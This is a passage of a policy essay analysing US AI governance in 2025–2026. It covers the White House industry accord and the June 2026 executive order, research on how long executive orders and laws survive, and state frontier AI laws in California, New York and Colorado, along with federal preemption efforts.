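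This goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it gives directors a defined job. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord does not require anyone to send them to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who measure different things. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

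Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and its text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

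Trump had also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal agencies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and senior officials from the Department of War and the federal personnel office, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Trump told them to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

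The consultation can give outsiders influence, but only if officials invite them and listen. The Force's other work has so far involved only officials and companies. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. These groups might steal or misuse American AI, and the department did not describe the task force as a check on AI developers.

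On 3 December members of the Force met the accord's signatories and agreed on dates for auditors and board reviews. CNA reported that the companies also promised to form their internal teams and announce a process for their controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These are the first promises under the accord that an outsider could check, at least in part. A journalist can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to judge the quality of its internal standards if the company does not publish them.

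### Would Congress have made the policy steadier?

Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) between the cancellation and the signing. Both are law professors, and Frazier had already proposed a similar review period with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, so he had some stake in the draft. They argue that the order was about as mild as a serious response could be, since it was voluntary, dealt mostly with the government's own defences and disclaimed any licensing power. They reason that if a few calls could stop even that, its opponents were objecting to the government having any settled role in the matter.

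Frazier and Rozenshtein do not think that cancelling such an order keeps the government out. Officials had already intervened over Mythos, and without a procedure they would go on doing so privately and case by case. In a real emergency they would have to improvise under political pressure, and the resulting rules could be far harsher than the ones the industry had just rejected. They conclude that as long as the president's policy depends on whom he last spoke to, stability will have to come from Congress.

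Trump signed the order a week later, which weakens their account of that order but not their general point. An agreement can also shift without anyone revoking it. People familiar with the matter told Semafor the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek state regulation, despite Trump's earlier order threatening states that pass AI laws he dislikes. The order's text had not changed, but OpenAI reportedly had an assurance about how the government would treat it.

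The accord could expose its signatories to antitrust suits, because they are competitors who agreed to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A president's signature on a voluntary accord does not protect the companies from such a suit. Only Congress can properly fix this, by writing an exemption.

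A statute would also have kept Sacks's phone call from cancelling a legal duty, though he could still have lobbied officials to enforce it gently. But a statute would be difficult to pass, because the same people can phone members of Congress. Frazier and Rozenshtein do not explain why lawmakers would resist that pressure if few voters are paying attention. Their argument concerns legal form, and they leave open whether Congress would need an organised public behind it before acting.

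### Do capabilities force governments to act?

Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, published the day after the signing, argues instead that advances in AI forced the shift. Advocates of AI safety had long predicted that models would become dangerous enough to threaten national security and that governments would then have to respond. Their opponents doubted that models would get that far, but Mythos did. Even an administration sympathetic to opponents of regulation then set up a system for examining models before release. Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and his vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

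If this is right, public mobilization matters much less than campaigners think. A government would rebuild safety policy whenever the technology required it, even if nobody campaigned for it and the previous government's policy was gone. Senator Mark Warner made a similar point. According to Newsday, he welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

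There is good evidence for part of this. Trump had no electoral reason to promise model testing in January 2025, and he was plainly reluctant in May 2026. The June order also fits a security response better than a response to voters. Kahn lists Americans' worries about AI, including jobs, education, children's mental health and data centres near their homes. The order deals with cyberattacks, which Mythos was good at, and with none of these worries.

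But Mythos was just as dangerous on 21 May, when Trump cancelled the order, as on 2 June, when he signed it. Its abilities can explain why an order reached his desk, but not the twelve-day delay or why the government's access shrank by two-thirds. Officials also restricted Mythos while leaving GPT-5.5, which has similar abilities, largely alone. Transformer concedes that Trump could change his mind again, that the system is voluntary, and that the order does not specify what happens if a model proves too risky.

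By the summer, AI agents had broken into companies, so the danger was no longer just a forecast. The government still endorsed what Trump called self-policing. If capabilities dictated policy, its response should have been firmer than the one in June. The table compares these responses with the reporting duty in Biden's order.

| | Biden's reporting duty (2023) | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
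|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must take part | Yes | No | No |
| Models covered | Those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified cyber threshold | The signatories' frontier models |
| Main dangers | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models breaking into systems |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and test results | Up to 30 days' access to the model | Nothing required |

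The later policies are not weaker in every way. The government can learn more from access to a model than from a company's own test results, and Biden's order did not require companies to hand over their models. The accord also covers a wider range of dangers than the June order, but it gives the government less, and neither compels anyone to do anything. Some policy did return out of necessity, in a form that the companies and Trump's advisers could accept.

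The shift also took more than sixteen months, and it depended on officials knowing about the danger. They knew about Mythos because Anthropic told them and chose to hold the model back. A government can't respond to a capability that only the developer's employees have seen. Under the June order, a developer can keep such a capability to itself, whereas Biden's threshold would have required it to report the training run and its safety tests.

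## How long do executive orders and laws last, and what decides it?

Biden's AI order stayed in force for less than fifteen months, which is unusually short. Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the executive orders signed since 1937. Shortly before Trump returned to office, Herhalt interviewed the political scientist Sharece Thrower for the Hoover Institution and cited her finding that five years pass on average before a president first amends or supersedes an order, and up to thirteen before one revokes it completely. Thrower replied that presidents may want to keep a predecessor's order, for example because it expands their own authority.

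### How researchers measure it

The thirteen-year figure covers only orders that presidents revoked. Most orders have no end date yet, and leaving them out makes orders look shorter-lived than they are. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients in a study are still alive, avoids this problem by counting the years each order has lasted so far.

The hazard rate is the share of orders still in force that the president revokes in a given year. In Thrower's data for a later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, which cover 1955 to 2013, it averaged 1.1%. If the rate stayed constant, about 80% of orders would still be in force after twenty years, and half would have been revoked after about sixty-three years. But the rate varies, and the analysis is meant to find which conditions raise or lower it.

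Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She separated traits fixed at signing, such as an order's legal basis, from political conditions that change later. Orders lasted longer if the president signed them while the other party controlled Congress. She argues that such a president expects Congress to retaliate, perhaps by cutting an agency's money or blocking nominees, and so writes a milder order that gives the next president less to object to. Orders based on a recent statute and orders on foreign policy also lasted longer. Presidents were more likely to revoke an order if their views were far from those of the president who signed it.

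*Between Two Fires* finds that unpopular presidents revoke fewer of their predecessors' orders. The odds that a president would revoke an order in a given year were 83% lower if 46% of the public disapproved of the president than if 28% did. They were also 86% lower if the other party controlled Congress.

This is some of the best evidence that public opinion protects orders, but it concerns the president's general popularity. Thrower also tested whether presidents were less likely to revoke an order if many people named its subject as the country's most important problem, and found no statistically significant effect. Orders covered by the New York Times were more likely to change. These findings don't suggest that public interest in AI would have protected Biden's order from a president with a friendly Congress.

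*Executive Action that Lasts*, by Lowande and Poznansky, corrects errors in Thrower's data and extends the series to January 2021. The original credited 65 revocations to the wrong president, mostly because two presidents serve in a year when the office changes hands. A bigger problem was a single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986, which revoked more than 360 earlier orders, about 23% of all the revocations in the original data. Reagan's White House described these orders as "obsolete or inactive", and revoking them let him advertise his campaign against red tape but changed almost no policy. A statistical model that treats the 1986 order as 360 separate decisions to reverse a predecessor will give misleading results, and Thrower's own check shows that her main effects weaken without it.

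With the errors fixed, her original model still gives broadly similar results. But Lowande and Poznansky found that they could make most of the effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero by changing which factors they controlled for. The most robust finding was that presidents revoke the orders of presidents they disagree with. The claim that divided government produces longer-lasting orders is therefore plausible but less certain than it first seemed.

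### When revoking an order changes little

Trump's border wall shows another reason policies last. Biden paused construction in 2021, but the miles of barrier Trump's government built are still standing. Stopping the work was also expensive, because officials had to cancel contracts and government lawyers had to reverse their position in court cases over the land. Lowande and Poznansky use the term "outcome immutability" for the degree to which revoking a policy cannot undo what it has already done. They reasoned that presidents gain less from revoking orders whose effects are harder to undo, and so will revoke them less often.

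To test this, they sorted nearly 6,500 orders into two groups. They counted an order as hard to undo if it gave up something the government could not get back (such as land or secret documents), moved or altered property, or assigned property or staff to a specific purpose. A computer sorted 63% of the orders by searching for certain phrases in their titles, and the two researchers read the rest without knowing which president had signed them. When both researchers sorted the same sample of 200 orders, they agreed on 88.5%.

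About 41% of the orders counted as hard to undo. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of these and 30% of the others. In the next presidential term alone, presidents revoked 11% of orders on average. In that term, a successor from the other party was about 4.5 percentage points more likely to revoke an order than one from the same party, and orders signed while one party held both the presidency and Congress were about 3 points more likely to be revoked. Both effects seemed to come mainly from orders that were easy to undo, but for changes of party, the difference between the two kinds of order was too uncertain to rely on. Presidents may enjoy revoking a rival's order even if it makes no practical difference.

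Barack Obama's order on military equipment had effects that outlasted it. In 2015, after the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, he recalled some of the surplus equipment that the Defense Department had given to local police, including tracked armoured vehicles, bayonets and grenade launchers. Police forces returned all of it within six months. The army had no use for most of it, so the department had much of it scrapped, and soldiers in Michigan blew up the old vehicles during target practice. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the destroyed vehicles could not be reissued, and the general supply of equipment to the police did not grow.

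How long an order stays in force on paper is a poor measure of how long its effects last. Trump revoked Obama's order, but its results stayed. Many of the orders that Reagan revoked in 1986 had stopped doing anything decades earlier. Lowande and Poznansky report that presidents never revoked three quarters of orders, but that does not mean three quarters of them still matter.

Hard-to-undo orders have also become less common. They were a majority until the early 1950s but have been about one in five since Reagan's time. Modern orders mostly start a process or change how agencies work, and a later president can stop a process. This is a problem for AI safety, because a duty to file quarterly reports ends as soon as officials stop asking for them, whereas a data centre on leased federal land would be hard to undo.

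### Laws and programmes

Congress often changes its own laws. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress amends some significant laws sooner than others. They found that laws were less durable when diverse coalitions wrote them, as happens when the parties share power or the House and Senate disagree. A strong, unified majority could write a law that protected its preferences against later change. The courts and political conditions after enactment also affected how long laws lasted unchanged.

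Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found in 2010 that Congress was more likely to end a federal programme if the balance between the parties had shifted since Congress created it.

Thrower found that executive orders signed under divided government last longer, but Maltzman and Shipan found that laws passed under it are less durable. The findings may differ partly because Thrower counted full revocations, while Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments, which leave most of a law in place. *Between Two Fires* shows that when Congress was more capable of acting, presidents revoked fewer orders even as they amended more of them.

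Amendments can also improve a policy. In arguing for precise AI rules, Leicht assumes that sensible rules will have to change as the technology does. A testing law that Congress updated every few years would look fragile in Maltzman and Shipan's data, but it could protect people better than one that was never updated.

Referendums give better evidence about cause. In *How long do policy changes matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote probably had about as much support as one that won 49.5%, so later differences between them mostly result from one passing and the other failing. A century later, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers, which states had adopted after the vote. His smaller samples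 of legislation from Congress and the states showed a similar pattern.

He attributes this persistence to people no longer paying attention, rather than to public support. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies gained support over time. Repealing a policy takes as much effort as passing one, and after the vote few politicians care enough to try. Policies were less likely to last if they received more news coverage before the campaign, directly affected more people, or concerned a subject in which interest could be expected to grow after the vote.

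A technical rule on an obscure topic can survive because nobody thinks about it, but AI already draws political attention. Republicans wrote the repeal of Biden's AI order into their platform within nine months of its signing. Any rule for frontier models that Congress passes in the next few years will face lawmakers who think about AI more than their predecessors did. Mobilization would draw more attention to the rule, from opponents as well as supporters.

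Lowande and Poznansky wrote that research had not explicitly compared how long policies made by legislatures and by executives last. Freitas-Groff comes closest to a direct comparison in a reply to a reader, where he mentions a study that found an even lower repeal rate for executive orders than he had found for referendums. But he points out that a repeal rate cannot show whether the policy would have existed anyway. It also doesn't count orders that agencies quietly stopped following. The common belief that statutes outlast orders is reasonable, but it rests mainly on the legal rules for removing each.

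### How a policy creates its own defenders

Policy feedback occurs when a policy creates groups and habits that later protect or attack it. Social Security is the standard example. Tens of millions of people come to depend on its pensions and vote against politicians who threaten to take them away. Policy feedback differs from outcome immutability, which means that a policy's results cannot be undone. If a president opens a stretch of coast to drilling, the oil that companies pump out cannot go back into the ground. The same decision also creates feedback, because the companies will lobby to keep drilling and beachfront owners may organise to stop them.

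The political scientist Foster traces the process for cannabis, which federal law bans. In 2009 Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors in a memo not to prioritise prosecuting people who used or sold the drug for medical purposes under state law. Colorado and Washington then voted in 2012 to legalise recreational use. The department responded with a second memo that left most enforcement to the states, though many observers had expected the government to sue them or send in federal agents.

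This allowed a legal cannabis industry to grow. Businesses hired workers, paid hundreds of millions of dollars in taxes and spent far more on lobbying than their opponents. By 2016 Microsoft was offering software that helped state governments track cannabis sales. Politicians in these states began to see the industry as part of the local economy.

Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, opposed legalisation and withdrew the memos in January 2018. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, responded by blocking 20 Justice Department nominees for three months, until the administration promised to leave Colorado's industry alone. The policy's beneficiaries had kept it in place without the memos, and two years after Sessions withdrew them, the department had apparently not resumed enforcement.

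The same mechanism can work through the courts. In 2012 Obama's government began to protect from deportation many immigrants brought to the country illegally as children. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked Trump's attempt to end the programme. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials had failed to consider the people who had enrolled in degree programmes, started businesses and bought homes because of it. Officials could have decided that other concerns mattered more, but only after weighing these interests. Foster suggests that the court may also have been deferring to a newly powerful group.

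The American tax reform of 1986, by contrast, lost much of its effect after it passed, as the political scientist Eric Patashnik describes in his book *Reforms at Risk*. Congress cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28% and paid for this by closing many tax breaks. Both parties supported the bargain, but no group had much reason to defend it. Closing one tax break saves each taxpayer a few dollars at most, while the industry that lost it has a lot to gain from getting it back. Over the following years Congress raised the top rate again and added new breaks, though it never repealed the reform as a whole.

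The cannabis policy survived after Sessions withdrew the memos, while the tax reform remained law but lost much of its substance. In both cases the outcome depended on whether someone, not necessarily the public, had a concentrated interest in the policy. Activists and voters made the cannabis industry possible at the state level, but by 2018 much of the policy's defense came from companies and a senator.

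A policy can have a large movement behind it and still last only as long as its party holds office. Since Reagan introduced the "Mexico City policy", which denies American aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, Democratic presidents have rescinded it and Republican presidents have reissued it, even though both sides of the abortion debate have some of the best-organised campaigners in American politics. Foster's explanation is that some policies do little to change the balance of power between the groups that fight over them, so their survival depends on who is president.

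Foster's account helps explain why nobody fought for the reporting duty in Biden's AI order. The duty burdened a few companies and produced confidential reports for the Commerce Department, but gave hospitals, banks and households nothing they would have missed. Trump's June 2026 order has slightly better prospects, because its "trusted partners" gain early access to powerful models. If utilities and banks come to depend on that access, they will have a reason to object if a later president tries to end it.

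There is little research on whether organised groups protect executive orders in general. Thrower writes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* that scholars still need to study how interest groups affect which orders presidents choose to alter. She also asks whether orders last longer if more agencies help to write them. The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige has found preliminary evidence that longer deliberation inside the government helps orders last. The case studies show that beneficiaries can save a policy, but not how often this happens, because researchers pick cases in which something interesting occurred.

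Feedback also raises a question of legitimacy. The law professors Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians can entrench themselves by passing policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, and that this can achieve the same results as changing the formal rules. Courts and scholars tend to object only to rule changes. When a policy survives because it has enriched the people who defend it, its survival is weak evidence of what voters want.

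### Biden's AI order as a test

Biden signed his order under divided government, with Republicans controlling the House. His successor came from the other party and had majorities in both chambers of Congress. The reporting duty rested on a law from 1950, so it lacked the recent statutory backing that Thrower associates with longer-lasting orders.

Lowande and Poznansky would very probably have classed the order as easy to undo. Its title contains none of the phrases their computer searched for, so they would have had to read the order to classify it. Most of its text assigns tasks to agencies. Their method doesn't count an order as hard to undo just because it may lead to a later action that is, or because it sets up a task force or advisory board. They put only about 10% of technology orders in the hard-to-undo group.

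Their published results allow a rough estimate of the chance that the next president revokes an order like Biden's. The model starts from a fixed number, adds or subtracts an amount for each condition, and turns the total into a probability. The simplest version, which uses only the type of order and the politics before and after it, starts at −2.395. Signing under divided government adds 0.518, a successor from the other party adds 1.455, and the combination of the two subtracts 0.979. The total is −1.401, which gives a probability of about 20% (1 ÷ (1 + e^1.401)). The table changes one condition at a time and assumes throughout that the next president's party controls Congress.

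| Order | Chance that the next president revokes it |
|---|---|
| Like Biden's: easy to undo, signed under divided government, other party wins the presidency | 20% |
| The same, but the president's own party keeps the presidency | 13% |
| The same as Biden's, but signed under unified government | 28% |
| The same as Biden's, but with results that are hard to undo | 10% |

In a version of the model that also accounts for inflation, wars and the passage of time, Biden's order has a little over a 25% chance of being revoked. These figures are rough because the estimated effects depend heavily on which factors the model includes, but both versions put the risk at around twice the average or more. Both also imply that such an order will probably survive the next presidency, though Trump revoked Biden's on his first day.

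The model omits some obvious factors, including the Republicans' promise to repeal the order. The order had also received wide press coverage and was unusually long, and *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents are more likely to change orders with either trait.

The model also relies on history that may no longer be a good guide. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. In January 2025 Trump rescinded 78 orders and memoranda in a day. Including memoranda raises that count, but not by enough to explain the difference. Thrower's data end in 2013 and Lowande and Poznansky's in January 2021, and a study that included the 2025 revocations would probably find shorter lives for recent orders. Trump also signed 217 orders in the first ten months of his second term, almost as many as in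 his whole first term, so his successor will have many more to consider revoking.

### Do orders fall because they are orders?

Presidents often sign an order because they cannot get a law, as Biden did in 2023. A policy that cannot get through Congress usually has weak supporters, strong opponents or both, and those are also reasons for a later government to remove it. If orders do not last as long as statutes, the reason may be the weakness of their supporters rather than their legal form. This is the main obstacle to learning from a comparison of orders and statutes, and Foster built a model to show how the problem arises.

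In Foster's illustration, policy is a position on a line. Current policy is at 0, and a group wants to move it left, into negative numbers. Congress prefers policy at 1, the group's opponents have a strength of 2, and a friendly president can move policy only as far as −0.5 by executive order. Lobbying shifts what Congress is willing to accept by the difference in strength between the two sides.

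A group with a strength of 4 moves Congress to 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, and Congress passes a law there. An unfriendly president who agrees with Congress that policy should be at 1 then takes office. The group is still strong enough to push them both to −1, so the law stays. If the group instead has a strength of 3, it moves Congress only to 0, no law passes, and the friendly president signs an order at −0.5. The group can move the next government only to 0 as well, so that government undoes the order.

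In this example the law lasted and the order fell, even though laws are no harder to repeal than orders in the model. The group's strength decided both which instrument it got and whether the policy survived. The order would also survive under the unfriendly government if feedback from it shifted the balance of strength by more than 0.5 in the group's favour, as the cannabis memos did in Foster's reading.

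The model shows only that strength could explain the whole difference. In practice, laws are harder to repeal than executive orders because repeal takes majorities in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Legal form must therefore explain some of the difference, but none of these studies measures how much.

Presidents also act alone through memoranda and proclamations. Kaufman and Rogowski, in *Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism*, found that when they counted these along with executive orders, presidents issued more directives under divided government than under unified government. If presidents choose their instrument to suit the politics, the orders in Thrower's data are a selected group. Those signed under divided government may have lasted longer partly because presidents had put their riskier decisions into other documents. Foster offers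 another possibility, that a president facing a hostile Congress picks subjects on which an order will win new supporters.

The two explanations lead to different advice for AI safety advocates. If legal form decides how long a policy lasts, advocates should get their rules into a statute by any route, including a quiet deal among insiders. If strength decides it, the same statute would be vulnerable as soon as its opponents took power, because they could stop enforcing it without repealing it. While the cannabis industry was growing, the federal ban stayed in force, but the Justice Department largely chose not to apply it in states that had legalised the drug.

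## Have AI laws passed by legislatures lasted better than executive orders?

Colorado's AI Act lasted nearly two years, several months longer than Biden's AI order, but it never applied to anyone. Lawmakers postponed it, the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it, and the legislature replaced it about six weeks before it was due to take effect. By contrast, the Commerce Department did collect some information under the reporting requirement in Biden's order.

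Since 2024, legislatures have repealed AI laws, delayed them, and removed duties from them while keeping their titles. Officials have also agreed not to enforce one AI law.

### California's veto and the milder law that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

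SB 1047 had unusually visible support for a technical bill. The youth group Encode Justice co-sponsored it, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in its favour. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models even when they were not used for risky purposes. The bill had polled well, but the campaign for it gave Newsom little reason to fear that a veto would lose him votes.

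Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require audits or ban the release of dangerous models. Anthropic endorsed it, and City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) says that lawmakers had made significant changes at the urging of AI developers.

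SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and is still in force, is the best example of a frontier AI statute that has lasted, though it has been in effect for less than a year. It also resembles the federal policies that survived Trump's return, because its drafters had already dropped what companies objected to most.

### New York's second draft

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was stronger than California's SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat like its sponsors, did not want to sign it unchanged. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with that of SB 53. More than 150 parents signed a letter asking her to approve the bill without changes.

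A New York custom let her avoid that choice. A governor may sign a bill on condition that legislative leaders pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The version legislators first approved was therefore law for fourteen weeks, and no company ever had to comply with it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two texts.

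| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A dedicated section | Removed |
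| Large developers covered | Those spending over $100 million on computing | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Required, with a fee |

The change in which companies count as large may leave some developers outside the law's heaviest duties. City & State New York points out that a developer can raise billions from investors while earning little revenue, and that Chinese developers often have lower revenue too.

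But the legislators won back the 72-hour deadline in the amendment, after Hochul proposed California's 15 days. They also got a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules, which California's law, SB 53, doesn't provide. Assembly member Alex Bores, a sponsor, said the result proved that SB 53 was a first step and not the ceiling that some in the industry claimed.

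The state has since prepared to enforce the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has opened a portal where large developers must register and set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November. These bodies will have staff and budgets that depend on the law, so they may become a constituency for keeping it, which Biden's reporting duty never had.

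Illinois restored a provision that New York had dropped. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Mondaq, 2026), and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. If the audits prove expensive or embarrassing, companies will have a new reason to seek changes to the law.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's act, SB 24-205, aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required companies that built or used "high-risk" systems to take care to avoid discrimination, and it also required users of those systems to assess their effects. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 while complaining about the burden on companies, and soon formed a working group to revise it.

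Colorado legislators first moved the starting date of the state's AI act from February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the act violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later, arguing that the act forced companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races and sexes while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says the intervention appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order of December 2025.

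Phil Weiser, the state attorney general, who is responsible for enforcing the act, then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. On 27 April, a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to enforce the act, or any law replacing it, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's next request for an injunction.

On 14 May Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, which both chambers had passed by overwhelming majorities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, a company has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask to correct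 wrong data and have a human reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation first.

Colorado repealed its original AI law but still has one. The current law gives individuals some useful rights, but it no longer requires companies to look for discrimination before it happens. A rejected job applicant can ask why she was turned down, but she is unlikely to learn from one explanation that the system rejects women more often than men.

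Even this law may begin without enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine put xAI's deadline for a new request at 11 June, four weeks after the signing. But the order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) can also be read as setting the deadline four weeks after the state finishes its rules for the new law. The state has until January 2027 to finish them, so on that reading the freeze could continue past the law's starting date.

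Business groups had pressed for the rewrite since 2024, and the lawsuit made it urgent. The act's defenders were mostly consumer and civil rights organisations, with little sign of wider public support. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

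xAI has done worse in Minnesota, where it sued to stop a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. Attorney General Keith Ellison fought the case. A federal court refused to block the ban on 31 July 2026, the day before it took effect, and refused again on 4 September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The legal questions differ from those in Colorado, so the court's decisions do not show that popular laws win lawsuits. Ellison's decision to fight is more telling. Few politicians would want to explain to voters why they gave up on such a ban, while Colorado's own governor had been trying to change his state's law since he signed it.

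### The fight over preemption

Congress could also override state AI laws by passing conflicting federal law, which is called preemption. AI companies have asked Congress to do this so that they can follow one national standard.

An attempt to stop states from enforcing most AI laws nearly succeeded in 2025. On 22 May the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote, with a clause that would have blocked enforcement for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money to comply with the rules for budget bills.

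Opposition then grew quickly. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that 40 state attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest organisations opposed the moratorium. So did seventeen Republican governors, child safety advocates and Steve Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and added exceptions. Within a day she gave up on the compromise and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

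Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he knew it would fail. Republican leaders needed almost every Republican vote to pass the budget, so a few determined opponents could have defeated the moratorium.

Public mobilization explains part of the result. Parents and other campaigners contacted senators, but the most influential people were officials defending their own power. An attorney general can want to keep her authority to sue AI companies without liking any particular AI law. Polis backed the moratorium, while Weiser opposed it. The coalition therefore protected states' right to make AI laws more than it protected the laws themselves, and ten months later it did nothing visible to save Colorado's law.

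Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill that autumn and failed. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot override state law on its own, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains, so the order directed agencies to put pressure on states in other ways. The Justice Department was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws could lose federal broadband money left over from building networks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain how existing federal law might preempt state rules, and the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard.

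The Justice Department met its deadline when the attorney general created the task force in a memo dated 9 January 2026. Most of the other work fell behind. In May, two months after Commerce's deadline, a National Law Review article still listed the work of all three other agencies as incomplete. On 1 July, seven weeks after Colorado repealed its AI law, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like that one where they conflict with a federal scheme.

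Kevin Frazier, who later co-wrote *AI Governance by Phone Call*, defended federal control on democratic grounds. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (2025), he argued that leaving AI regulation to the states subjects 300 million Americans to laws "enacted without their consent", made largely in Sacramento. He has a point, since a company that changes how it trains a model to satisfy California changes it for everyone. But his argument supports a federal statute, which Congress would have to pass, not an order meant to preempt state laws after Congress had refused to.

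Proposals in Congress have become narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years in return for federal disclosure and audit requirements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

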